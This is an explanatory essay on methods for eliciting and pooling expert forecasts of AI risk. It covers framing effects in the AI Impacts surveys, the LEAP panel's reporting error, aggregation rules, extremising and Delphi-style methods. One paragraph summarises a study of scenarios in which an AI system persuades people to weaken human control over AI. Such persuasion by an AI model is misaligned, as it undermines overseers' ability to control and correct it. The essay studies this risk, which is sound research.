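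*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper from the same group, objects to adding up the failure probabilities of separate components. The sum is a valid upper limit on the chance that at least one of the listed failures occurs. But a complex system can also fail because of how its parts interact, and a list made by examining each part alone will miss those failures. Touzet and colleagues recommend Bayesian networks, diagrams that specify how the probability of each event depends on the events leading to it. Where the cause of a link is unknown, they suggest copulas, mathematical functions that join separate probabilities with a chosen degree of dependence. Both methods make assumptions about links explicit, but someone still has to supply the numbers.

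Those numbers soon become too many to ask about. Five quantities make ten pairs, and ten make 45, as Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts. Most current models avoid the problem by assuming independence, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified. For example, an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping that software escape detection.

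Jackson and colleagues also report the view that many of these models in effect give a lower bound, because they include only some of the possible scenarios. That warning is reasonable, but the bound isn't guaranteed. Ignoring positive correlations between the steps of an attack makes the estimate too low, while ignoring them between alternative attacks makes the chance of at least one success too high. A model that does both could err in either direction, even if the experts' probabilities are right.

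### How much detail to ask for

Murray and colleagues describe a trade-off between broad and narrow questions. A narrow question is easier to answer, because the expert has fewer factors to weigh at once, and it can show which step matters most. But an expert who answers a broad question, such as whether a state's hackers will get into a system, can draw on experience of how often such attempts succeed by any route, while a list of specific steps will miss some routes. Experts may also imagine different routes when they answer the narrow questions, so the combined figure may not describe any coherent scenario.

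Their rule is to divide a step until an expert can estimate it, but to stop sooner if choosing the smaller parts would introduce more error than it removes. They also leave out steps that aren't necessary for success and avoid counting the same obstacle twice. Even so, a single risk model can take experts up to a month of part-time work. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe doubted whether so much detail was worthwhile when the evidence was poor, since the detail can make a result look more accurate than it is.

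To check their method, Murray and colleagues changed three of the twelve probabilities in one model, along with the reasons for them, before sending it to a cybersecurity expert. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the check involved only one person, and spotting a wrong probability for a single step is easier than noticing that a step is missing or that two steps are linked.

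Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026), in *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, discovered the trade-off by trial and error. They wanted researchers to assess five scenarios in which an AI system persuades someone to weaken human control over AI. Their first survey asked for an estimate of every variable in their model. It took far too long, and participants said it was hard to reason at that level of detail. The second asked for one overall judgement of each scenario, with a list of factors to keep in mind. This was too much to think about at once, and Levy et al. couldn't tell which factors had determined the answers.

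The final version had four questions about each scenario: how realistic it was, how much more likely persuasion would make a bad decision, how often such decisions arise and how serious the consequences would be. Participants then ranked the five scenarios by risk and rated their confidence in their answers. None of them complained that the questions were too detailed or too broad. But Levy and colleagues analysed answers from only eight people, and people can find a questionnaire manageable and still answer it inaccurately. The researchers consider the right level of detail an open question and think it probably depends on the type of risk.

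Their survey also had a problem with conditional probabilities. Some participants gave low estimates because they expected safeguards to stop the AI system, while others seem to have assumed that the safeguards had already failed and judged only what would happen next. Multiplying by the chance that the safeguards fail would be correct for the second group's estimates, but would count the safeguards twice in the first group's. Levy and colleagues recommend stating such assumptions in the question and asking for estimates under different assumptions.

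## How much do AI survey answers depend on the way the question is put?

The way a question is put can change the answers by decades. In the latest large survey of AI researchers, the date for a 50% chance that machines will be better and cheaper than people at every task was 2042. The date for a 50% chance that machines will be able to take over every occupation was 2098, although the two questions describe almost the same event. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the limitations of expert surveys.

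### Who answers the AI Impacts surveys

Both dates come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research project AI Impacts has run four times since 2016. Researchers answered the latest round in December 2024, but AI Impacts did not publish the results until September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at one of five leading AI conferences or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, and analysed 1,580 of them after removing those from people it had invited by mistake. Earlier rounds of the survey had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023.

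The response rate was 10%, so the people who replied may differ from those who didn't, for instance by being more worried or more excited about AI. AI Impacts also thinks its sample contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these venues.

AI Impacts randomly assigns its survey respondents to different versions of the questions. It asks some about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and others about full automation of labour (FAOL). It asks half the respondents for dates and half for probabilities, and it has three wordings for its question about human extinction. Because the assignment is random, the groups should be alike apart from chance, so a large difference between their answers must come from the questions. The low response rate doesn't invalidate these comparisons, but it limits what the answers show about AI researchers in general.

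### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) for respondents as the point when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It defines full automation of labor (FAOL) as the point when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply. For both, it asks respondents to consider whether automation is feasible, even if nobody has adopted it, and to ignore work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury.

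Someone who expects high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by a certain date should expect full automation of labor (FAOL) at about the same time. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation. HLMI is if anything the harder milestone, since people also do many tasks that aren't part of any occupation. In its paper on the 2023 round, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), AI Impacts acknowledges that reaching HLMI seems to imply that FAOL has already happened or is close.

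Respondents nevertheless put FAOL much later in each of the last three rounds. The dates below are pooled estimates of when each milestone will have a 50% chance of having happened.

| Round | HLMI | FAOL | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The difference between the forecast dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) has nearly halved, but both dates have also moved closer, so the answers haven't necessarily become more consistent. Counting from the year of each survey, FAOL was 3.8 times as far away as HLMI in 2022, 3.9 times in 2023 and 4.1 times in 2024.

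According to Portfolio, AI Impacts says it isn't clear why the dates for HLMI and FAOL differ so much, although the definitions and the way it asks the questions may contribute. Only the HLMI questions include an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption, so people who expect a war or a collapse in research funding would give later dates for FAOL.

This can't explain much of the gap. In 2023, the median answer for the chance of HLMI within 20 years was 30%, while for FAOL it was 2%. Suppose that a major disruption would rule out automation altogether. Then

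P(FAOL) = P(no disruption) × P(automation, given no disruption)

and turning 30% into 2% requires a 2/30, or 7%, chance of no disruption. Researchers would have to think that science was 93% likely to suffer a major disruption within 20 years, and it's hard to believe that many of them do.

The order of the questions could matter more. Adamczewski (2024) notes in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that people in the FAOL group first answer questions about specific occupations, including truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. Someone who has just predicted that surgery won't be automated for several decades will probably remember this when then asked about all occupations, and may think of other jobs that would be even harder to automate.

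People in the HLMI group get no such reminder. They may imagine HLMI as a single invention and estimate when someone will build it. Their dates could then easily be too early, since people tend to overestimate the chance that every part of a compound outcome will happen. The FAOL group may make the opposite mistake. Going through occupations one at a time resembles going through Carlsmith's list of premises, and critics of that method think long lists make likely outcomes look improbable.

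Full automation can't be more likely than the automation of any one occupation, so the answers about single occupations are a partial check on the answers about full automation. In 2023, the median answer for retail sales was a 50% chance of automation by 2043. The answers for the same 20 years were 30% for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 2% for full automation of labor (FAOL). Both are below 50%, so the check rules out neither.

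The words may also bring different things to mind, with "task" suggesting the short, well-defined problems on which researchers test AI systems and "occupation" suggesting years of responsibility for other people. AI Impacts can't separate these explanations with its present design, because the two groups differ in the definition, the instruction about science and the earlier questions. It could do so by asking some of the HLMI group about occupations first, and some of the FAOL group about full automation straight away.

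Articles that give a date from the survey usually give only the earlier one, for HLMI. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the paper on the 2023 round and found seven that gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both. The announcement of the previous round, *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022), acknowledged that its headline date of 2059 "biasedly" left out the answers about FAOL.

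Adamczewski treats high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) as two wordings of one question and combines the answers with equal weight. For 2023, this gives a 50% chance of automating "all tasks or occupations" by 2073. Publishing a single date would stop people from choosing the one they prefer. But 2073 is decades away from the typical answer to either question, and it depends on the equal weighting. Adamczewski concedes that a purist might call expert opinion on this subject undefined or unstable. Publishing both dates side by side seems better, because readers who see 2042 next to 2098 will know not to rely much on either.

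### Asking for a date or for a probability

AI Impacts also asks about each milestone in two ways. With the fixed-probabilities wording, respondents give the number of years until the milestone has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. With the fixed-years wording, they give the chance that it will happen within 10, 20 and 40 years, or 10, 20 and 50 years for FAOL. Adamczewski's report contains the median answers from 2023:

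| Question | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

AI Impacts got conflicting answers about when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive, depending on how it put the question. When it asked respondents how many years it would take for the chance of HLMI to reach 50%, the median answer was 20. When it asked for the chance of HLMI within 20 years, the median answer was 30%, and the median reached 50% only when the question was about 40 years.

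If two groups of respondents have the same consistent beliefs, the median date from one should match the median probability from the other exactly. Suppose half of the respondents think the chance of HLMI will reach 50% within 20 years. Those people must give HLMI at least a 50% chance of happening within 20 years, and the other half must give it less. The median probability for 20 years should therefore be 50%. Wording alone seems to have lowered the median probability by 20 percentage points, or added 20 years to the median date.

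Adamczewski found the same pattern for retail salespeople. Respondents asked for the chance of automation by 2043 gave a median answer of 50%. But when AI Impacts asked other respondents for the date at which the chance would reach 50%, about 85% of them gave 2043 or earlier. AI Impacts had already found that the fixed-years wording produces later forecasts throughout the survey.

Asking for dates seems to make the whole forecast earlier, which the tendency to give ranges that are too narrow can't explain. Respondents who give dates for 10%, 50% and 90% are in effect giving an 80% range with a best guess inside it. If their ranges were merely too narrow, their 10% dates would be too late and their 90% dates too early. But the median 10% date for HLMI was only five years away, compared with the ten years implied by the fixed-years wording.

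Respondents may also take hints from the numbers in the question. Someone who sees 10, 20 and 40 years could assume these cover the period that matters, and choose three rising probabilities that leave some probability for later dates. Respondents who have to supply the dates themselves get no such hint. This is a guess, but AI Impacts could test it by changing the years.

Asking about full automation of labor (FAOL) instead of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) changes the answers much more than asking for probabilities instead of dates. Among people who gave dates, the median for a 50% chance was 20 years for HLMI and 70 years for FAOL. AI Impacts reports separate dates for the two milestones but combines the date and probability answers within each, so its headline dates depend partly on how many people got each wording.

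Answers vary more between researchers asked the same question than between different wordings of it. When asked for the chance of HLMI within 20 years, the middle 70% of respondents gave answers from 4% to 75%. Wording therefore isn't the main reason researchers' forecasts differ, but it does shift the median, which is usually the only figure readers see.

The wording also matters when comparing survey rounds. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the median answers in 2016 were 50 years for a 10% chance of full automation of labor, 100 years for a 50% chance and 200 years for a 90% chance. By 2023, the median answers were 40, 70 and 100 years. AI Impacts kept its wording much the same, so this is better evidence that opinions changed than a comparison between surveys with different questions would be.

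### Three questions about extinction

AI Impacts asks each respondent one of three wordings of its question about the worst outcomes. In the general wording, respondents estimate the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second wording is about the same outcome resulting from human inability to control advanced AI systems, and the third is about AI advances causing it within the next 100 years.

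Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, summarises the 1,321 answers to the general question in 2023. The median was 5%, the mean was 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%.

The other two wordings describe narrower events, so neither should get a higher probability than the general one. If humanity dies out because it can't control AI, AI advances have caused its extinction. But according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, the 2023 median was 10% for the question about inability to control AI and 5% for the others. This resembles Kahneman and Tversky's experiment about Linda, in which separate groups gave higher estimates for feminist bank tellers than for bank tellers. No single researcher contradicted themselves, but mentioning a cause seems to have made the outcome easier to imagine.

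A doubling of the median overstates how much the answers differ. People usually give round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few of them change their answers. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the question, so the wording changed this share by at most 13 percentage points.

The same caution applies to the change between rounds. In 2024, the median answer to the general question rose from 5% to 10%, but the mean rose by only about two points, to 18.3%. Across all three wordings, the mean answer from 1,489 people was 18.2%, and 51% of them answered at least 10%. If a few more of them had said 5%, the combined median could have been well below 10%.

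Since the mean for the general wording was almost the same as the mean for all three wordings, the other two must have averaged about 18% between them. The wording may have made little difference in 2024, or one of the narrower questions may have produced higher answers and the other lower ones.

AI Impacts also asks respondents to suppose that HLMI exists and divide 100% among five kinds of long-run effect, from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as an example of the last. The median for "extremely bad" was 5% in both 2016 and 2023. This is surprising, because the question assumes HLMI and includes terrible outcomes other than extinction, so its answers should be higher than those to the general question. People may give the worst outcome a lower probability when they must also assign probabilities to four others.

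Questions that don't ask for a probability can leave a very different impression. In the 2024 round, 43% of researchers thought that AI causing a catastrophe in the next 30 years deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 83% thought the same about AI making false information easier to spread. Portfolio also mentions a study in which more than 4,000 AI researchers described their main concern in their own words, and only 3% named existential risk.

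These results come from different samples and don't contradict each other. A researcher can think there is a 10% chance of extinction and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. But one journalist could truthfully write that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of extinction or something comparable, and another that only 3% name existential risk as their main concern.

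### Percentages and odds

The largest framing effect in this area comes from a test that the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023. The institute asked members of the public how likely humanity was to die out by 2100. The median was 5% when people answered with a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X".

A 5% chance of extinction is 750,000 times as high as a chance of 1 in 15 million. With a world population of about eight billion, the first means 400 million expected deaths and the second about 530, so a government would respond very differently to them.

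Probably neither answer is a considered estimate. Most people give percentages as whole numbers, so someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely may write 1% or 5% without meaning to distinguish it from one in a thousand. The odds format makes it easy to write a very large number, and "one in a million" is a common way to say something won't happen. As with the confidence scales in the quiz experiments, people seem to pick a part of the scale that feels right and think less about what the number means.

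AI Impacts asks its respondents for percentages. The format should affect AI researchers less than most people because they work with probabilities much more, but they aren't used to estimating the chance of human extinction. A survey could easily test the effect by asking half of them for a percentage and the other half for an answer in the form "1 in X". Showing respondents their answer in both forms would also help, since someone who writes 5% might reconsider when they see "1 in 20".

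### Forecasting what a panel will say

The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up its own panel, LEAP, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the panel's design. Every month, the institute surveys computer scientists, economists and technologists about AI's future capabilities, adoption and effects, and compares their views with the public's.

One question described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant but doesn't transform society. In the rapid one, it writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer.

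Nobody will be able to look up which of these scenarios happened by 2030. The institute therefore asked panellists to forecast what share of the panel would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the closest match to what had happened. On average, they forecast 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress. But the institute reported these figures as probabilities, writing that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario.

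A forecast share and a probability can be equal, but they don't have to be. Suppose an expert is 70% sure that progress will be rapid, and thinks it will be so obvious by 2030 that almost all panellists will agree. The expert thus sees a 70% chance that nearly 100% of the panel will choose "rapid" and a 30% chance that almost nobody will. The expected share is

0.7 × 100% + 0.3 × 0% = 70%

which matches the expert's probability. But the expert's median forecast is near 100%, because the share is more likely than not to be that high. If the expert reads the question as a request for the most likely share, the answer is again near 100%. Two experts with identical beliefs could therefore answer 70% and 100%.

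Suppose an expert is certain that 2030 will be hard to classify and that exactly 23% of the panel will choose "rapid". The mean and median of this expert's forecast are both 23%, but they see no chance that a majority will choose that scenario. Another expert might see a 23% chance that everyone will choose it and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both have an expected share of 23%, so the published average can't show which kind of belief the panellists had.

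The expected share is the probability that a panellist picked at random in 2030 will choose the scenario. The average would also be the probability of rapid progress only if panellists expected the panel to be nearly unanimous and all answered with the mean, and there is no reason to assume either.

The institute corrected its report after critics, including the pseudonymous blogger titotal, pointed out the error. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the panel, the institute now writes that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario as the closest match. It also makes clear that the state of AI may match only some of the claims in the scenario's description.

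The second change also matters, because the rapid scenario is a list of achievements, and the first version of the report could easily have led readers to think that experts saw a 23% chance of all of them. The question didn't ask for the chance that every item would come true, and AI might come closest to the rapid scenario in 2030 without having cured any cancers.

Another complaint was that even the slow scenario described considerable progress, so panellists who expected AI to stall had no suitable option. In its defence, the question asked for the closest match, so someone who expected almost no progress could still choose "slow". But people may assume that the options cover the reasonable range of opinion and move their answers towards the middle. The results also don't show how many of the panellists who chose "slow" expected that scenario and how many expected much less progress.

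The institute could have avoided the confusion between shares and probabilities by asking each panellist for the chance that most of the panel would choose the rapid scenario.

Agreement by a majority either happens or doesn't, so the answer would be a probability. An expert wouldn't have to choose between a mean and a median. The expert who is 70% sure and expects near-unanimity should answer 70%, and the one certain of a 23% share should answer 0%. But small differences in the share experts expect could change their answers greatly. Someone certain that 45% of the panel will choose "rapid" should answer 0%, while someone certain of 55% should answer 100%. The answer would also still be a forecast of what panellists will say, and their idea of rapid progress may change as AI improves.

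## How should the answers of many experts be combined?

When 1,500 AI researchers answer the same question, most readers see only one number, and the analyst's choice of how to compute it can change a forecast by centuries. No rule is right for every purpose, but the median is a sensible pooled estimate for most questions about AI risk, as long as the analyst also publishes the mean and the spread of answers. For a compound outcome, the analyst should combine each expert's own probabilities before pooling across experts.

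### The mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds

The mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of experts, and the median is the middle answer when they are in order. For the geometric mean of odds, the analyst converts each probability *p* to odds, *p* / (1 − *p*), so that 10% becomes 1/9. The analyst then multiplies the odds of all *n* experts, takes the *n*th root and converts the result back to a probability:

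pooled odds = (odds₁ × odds₂ × … × oddsₙ)^(1/*n*)

pooled probability = pooled odds / (1 + pooled odds)

If three experts put a risk at 1%, 5% and 60%, the mean is 22%, the median is 5% and the geometric mean of odds is 8.5%.

Adamczewski uses two experts to show how differently the mean and the geometric mean of odds treat small probabilities:

| Answers | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
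| 1% and 10% | 5.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.1% and 10% | 5.05% | 1.0% |

One expert has cut their estimate to a tenth of what it was. The mean has hardly changed, but the geometric mean of odds has fallen by two-thirds. This sensitivity is an advantage if the expert can tell a risk of one in 100 from a risk of one in 1,000, and a drawback if they just meant "very unlikely".

The geometric mean of odds fails when anyone answers 0% or 100%. The odds for 0% are zero, so a single answer of 0% among a thousand makes the pooled estimate zero. The odds for 100% are infinite, and if one expert says 0% and another says 100%, the result is undefined. AI surveys get many such answers. When AI Impacts asked people in 2023 for the chance of full automation of labor within ten years, at least half said 0%.

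An analyst can replace each 0% with a small number, but the result depends on which number they choose. If two experts say 0% and 10%, replacing the zero with 1% gives a pooled estimate of 3.2%, while replacing it with 0.1% gives 1.0%. When Adamczewski tried this on the AI Impacts data, he had to raise every probability below 10% to 10% and lower every one above 90% to 90% to get roughly the same result as the ordinary mean. He considers this extreme, since AI Impacts asks for dates at 10% and 90%.

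In *Every pooling rule has its world*, Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) worked out when each rule gives the correct probability. The mean is correct if one of the experts' views applies and nobody knows which. The geometric mean of odds is correct if the experts are all repeating the same evidence. If the experts have independent evidence and started from the same probability, the analyst should multiply their odds without taking a root, after correcting for the starting probability if it wasn't 50%.

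If two experts say 30% and 80%, the three rules give 55%, 57% and 63%, so the event is more likely than not under all of them. If the experts say 1% and 10%, the rules give 5.5%, 3.2% and 0.1%, so the choice of rule matters most for unlikely disasters.

An online essay, *Average probabilities, not log odds*, considers the same pair of 1% and 10% and favours the mean. The mean suits someone who thinks one of the experts is right but can't tell which, because if the two figures are equally likely to be right, the overall probability is 5.5%. It also prevents one expert who is wrongly certain of safety from cancelling everyone else's warnings. The case for the mean is weaker if each expert has only part of the evidence, since neither figure then reflects all of it.

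### What Adamczewski changed

AI Impacts fits a curve to each respondent's three answers, showing how the probability of a milestone rises over time, and then takes the mean of all the curves. Adamczewski instead used the median when he combined the 2023 answers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL). He also used curves that pass through all three of a respondent's answers, which the original curves often missed. The table shows when the pooled probability reaches 20%, 50% and 80%.

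| Analysis | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original method, HLMI | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Original method, FAOL | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Adamczewski, both together | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(AI Impacts published 2116, not 2110, as the 50% date for FAOL.)

The year 2843 shows a weakness of the mean. If more than a fifth of respondents think something will almost certainly never happen, the mean can't reach 80%, however sure everyone else is. Most respondents gave answers whose curves show full automation as nearly certain by 2500, but a minority's curves are still low enough then to hold the mean down. The median depends only on the middle of the group, so it rises from low to high probabilities over a shorter period. This makes the pooled forecast look more confident, but only because the median isn't affected by how extreme the minority's answers are.

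Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement. He chose it because it gives the same result whether the analyst pools the probabilities for each year or the years for each probability. The mean gives different results, and it is useless for pooling years because a few respondents give enormous numbers. For a 50% chance of full automation, the median answer was 70 years and the mean was 784,000 years. His new curves, by contrast, made almost no difference to the pooled estimates.

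### Disagreement between experts and the uncertainty of each expert

The mean of two experts' answers is 50% both when each says 50% and when one says 0% and the other says 100%. In the first case, they agree that the outcome is uncertain. In the second, neither is uncertain, but they disagree completely.

The same thing happens with dates. When an analyst averages several experts' probability distributions, the variance of the result has two parts:

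pooled variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of their expected dates

Suppose one expert expects a milestone in 2040 and another in 2080, each with a standard deviation of five years. The pooled variance is 25 + 400 = 425, so the pooled forecast is 2060 with a standard deviation of about 21 years. Two experts who both expect 2060, each with a standard deviation of 21 years, would produce almost the same figures. But evidence or discussion might settle the first pair's disagreement, whereas the second pair agree that nobody can predict the date precisely.

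Adamczewski recommends publishing the range that contains the middle half of experts. For automation by 2048, his pooled estimate was 20%, but the middle half of experts ranged from 1% to 60%. For 2103, the pooled estimate was 80%, and the middle half ranged from 25% to 100%. Some of this spread comes from combining the two milestones.

AI Impacts instead drew a 95% confidence interval around its mean curve. The interval shows how much the mean might change with a different sample of researchers. With thousands of respondents, it is narrow even if they disagree widely, and a casual reader could easily mistake it for the range of opinion. Adamczewski notes that a band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the entire chart.

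### Multiplying before averaging

For a compound outcome, the analyst has to both multiply probabilities and pool them, and the order can change the answer. Suppose a disaster requires two steps, and two experts estimate the chance of each step, assuming for the second that the first has happened:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9% |
| Expert B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 9% |
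| Mean | 0.5 | 0.5 | 25% or 9% |

Both experts think the chance of disaster is 9%. If the analyst averages their answers for each step and then multiplies the averages, the result is 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%, which neither expert would accept. The geometric mean of odds gives the same result here, because odds of 9 and 1/9 also average to even odds at each step.

Averaging first can also make the answer too low. If expert A gives 90% to both steps and expert B gives 10% to both, multiplying each expert's own answers gives 81% and 1%, with a mean of 41%. Averaging first gives 25% again. This pattern seems likely in surveys about AI risk, where someone worried about one step is probably worried about the others too.

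The analyst should therefore multiply each expert's own probabilities first and then take the median of the results. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), an analysis of forecasting tournaments, gives some evidence for the median. It pooled the first thirty forecasts on each question and found that the median was generally more accurate than the mean. However, those questions had known outcomes, and the same might not hold for AI forecasts decades ahead.

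A drawback of multiplying first is that every expert has to answer every question, including those outside their field. If expert A in the table is the authority on step 1 and expert B on step 2, the best estimate might be 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, which is far from the result of either order of averaging. A study that relies on specialists may have to pool each step separately, and should then say that the result is not the opinion of any expert.

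The median can hide the views of a large minority. If 51 experts put the risk of a catastrophe at 1% and 49 put it at 50%, the median is 1% and the mean is about 25%. A government deciding how much to spend on prevention shouldn't ignore the 49, so a report should give the mean as well as the median. Medians are also unsuitable when experts divide 100% among several outcomes, because the medians may not add up to 100%, as means always do. If three experts each put all 100% on a different one of three outcomes, the median for every outcome is zero.

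### Why pooling overconfident experts can give an underconfident estimate

Suppose eleven experts answer a series of yes-or-no questions. Each assigns a probability of 80% to the answer they favour but is right only 70% of the time, so each is overconfident by 10 points. If their errors are independent, seven or eight of them favour the right answer to a typical question. The mean probability for the answer that most of them favour is about 63%, because the experts who disagree lower it. But that answer is right 92% of the time, since six or more of the eleven are seldom wrong together, so the mean is underconfident by 29 points.

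Now suppose the eleven experts rely on the same information and always give the same answer. Their mean confidence is 80%, but they are right 70% of the time, so pooling leaves their overconfidence unchanged.

Ariely, Au and colleagues (2000), in *The Effects of Averaging Subjective Probability Estimates Between and Within Judges*, found both patterns in real data. They reanalysed the answers of 60 Swedish students to 120 questions about randomly chosen pairs of countries. Single students were fairly well calibrated, and the statements they gave a probability above 50% were true 82% of the time. This rose to 90% for the averages of six students and 95% for the average of all 60. The averages separated true statements from false ones better but became increasingly underconfident, even though the students' errors were not independent (the average correlation between their estimates was 0.40).

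The benefit was much smaller when other participants had chosen the questions (a rise from 65% to 75%). In another experiment, everyone had the same information, the density of a bone, and judged how likely the skeleton was to be a man's. Averaging the estimates of up to 20 people removed random errors and brought the results close to the correct probabilities, without making them underconfident.

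If a pooled estimate is underconfident, an analyst can push it towards 0% or 100%, which forecasters call extremising. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, use the formula

adjusted probability = *p*^*a* / (*p*^*a* + (1 − *p*)^*a*)

where *a* is greater than 1. With *a* = 2.5, a pooled estimate of 60% becomes 73%.

One of their two reasons is that the scale has ends. If the best estimate is 99%, an expert's error can lower it a lot but raise it by only one point, so random errors pull the mean, but not the median, towards the middle. The other reason, which applies to both, is that forecasters who know they lack some of the evidence sensibly hold back from extreme answers. If all of them say 60% on the basis of different evidence, someone who had all of it could be much more confident. But if every forecaster has all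 the available information, *a* should be 1, which leaves the estimate unchanged.

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives the example of a coin whose chance of landing heads is unknown, with every chance from 0% to 100% equally likely at the start. Anyone who sees it land heads once should give a 2/3 chance of heads on the next flip. If two experts have each seen it land heads once, their pooled estimate should be 2/3 if they saw the same flip and 3/4 if they saw different flips. Both experts report 2/3 in either case, so an analyst can't tell from their answers alone whether to extremise. Multiplying their odds would give 80%, which is too high even for different flips, because the flips come from the same coin.

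In real forecasts too, the right adjustment seems to depend on how much information forecasters share. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) reports that averages from teams of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, often need little or no extremising.

Which way to push the average is also open to question. *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* argues for moving it away from the event's base rate rather than away from 50%. On several public data sets, its method made the average *less* extreme in 18% to 73% of cases.

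The choice of starting point could greatly change estimates of AI risk. Suppose experts' pooled estimate for a catastrophe is 10%, and an analyst extremises it with a mild *a* of 1.5. Pushing the estimate away from 50% lowers it to 3.6%. Pushing it away from a base rate of 1%, by raising the ratio between the pooled odds and the base-rate odds to the same power, increases it to 27%. Nobody knows the base rate of AI catastrophes, and there are no past outcomes from which to estimate *a*. AI experts also read many of the same papers and test results, which weakens the case for extremising at all. Surveys of AI risk should publish their pooled estimates without extremising them.

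### Delphi, IDEA and Cooke's method

An analyst can only combine the answers that experts give. Structured group methods are meant to improve those answers before pooling, or to identify whose answers deserve more weight.

The Delphi method, which dates from the early Cold War, works as follows:

1. Experts answer privately and explain their reasons.
2. The organisers show everyone the spread of answers and the reasons, without names.
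3. The experts answer again, changing whatever they like.
4. The organisers repeat this for a planned number of rounds or until the answers settle, and then pool them.

Because the answers are anonymous, nobody has to contradict a senior colleague in public. Seeing other people's reasons can also expose disagreements that come from reading the question differently. But experts may move towards the middle just because other people's answers are there, so a narrower spread after three rounds doesn't prove that the answers are more accurate.

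IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Experts first research the questions and answer them privately, often in the four-step format. A facilitator then shows them each other's answers without names and leads a discussion in which they compare evidence and check that they understand the questions the same way. Afterwards, each expert gives a second private estimate, and the analyst combines these estimates, usually by taking a simple mean. The experts do not have to agree. Murray and colleagues, who use IDEA in their models of AI risk, describe it as a modified Delphi method.

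Roger Cooke's method, published in 1991, gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions whose answers the analyst knows but the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives three values, which the true figure has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. Over 20 questions, a calibrated expert should expect one true figure to fall below the lowest value, nine in each of the two middle intervals and one above the highest value.

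An expert's accuracy score is the probability that a calibrated expert would miss this pattern by at least as much through bad luck. If three true values fall below an expert's ranges and three above, with seven in each middle interval, the score is about 0.10. With five in each of the four places, it is about 0.0001. The analyst weights each expert by this score multiplied by another that rewards narrow ranges, and can give no weight to experts whose accuracy score falls below a cutoff. The pooled estimate is the weighted mean of the experts' estimates. If one expert says 10% and has three times the weight of another who says 40%, the pooled estimate is 17.5%, compared with 25% under equal weights.

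In Cooke's method, experts' accuracy scores can differ by a factor of hundreds, so one or two experts often get nearly all the weight. This is reasonable if the test questions resemble the real ones. For AI, an analyst could test experts on benchmark scores or company spending, but someone who predicts next year's benchmark scores well may have no special insight into human extinction. The method therefore suits short-term questions about AI better than the long-term ones that concern people most.

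### A Delphi study of 272 experts

Saeri, Graham and colleagues ran a three-round Delphi study between September and November 2025, reported in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They recruited 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds. For each of 24 risks, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming business as usual and once assuming that governments and companies would take practical, cost-effective precautions.

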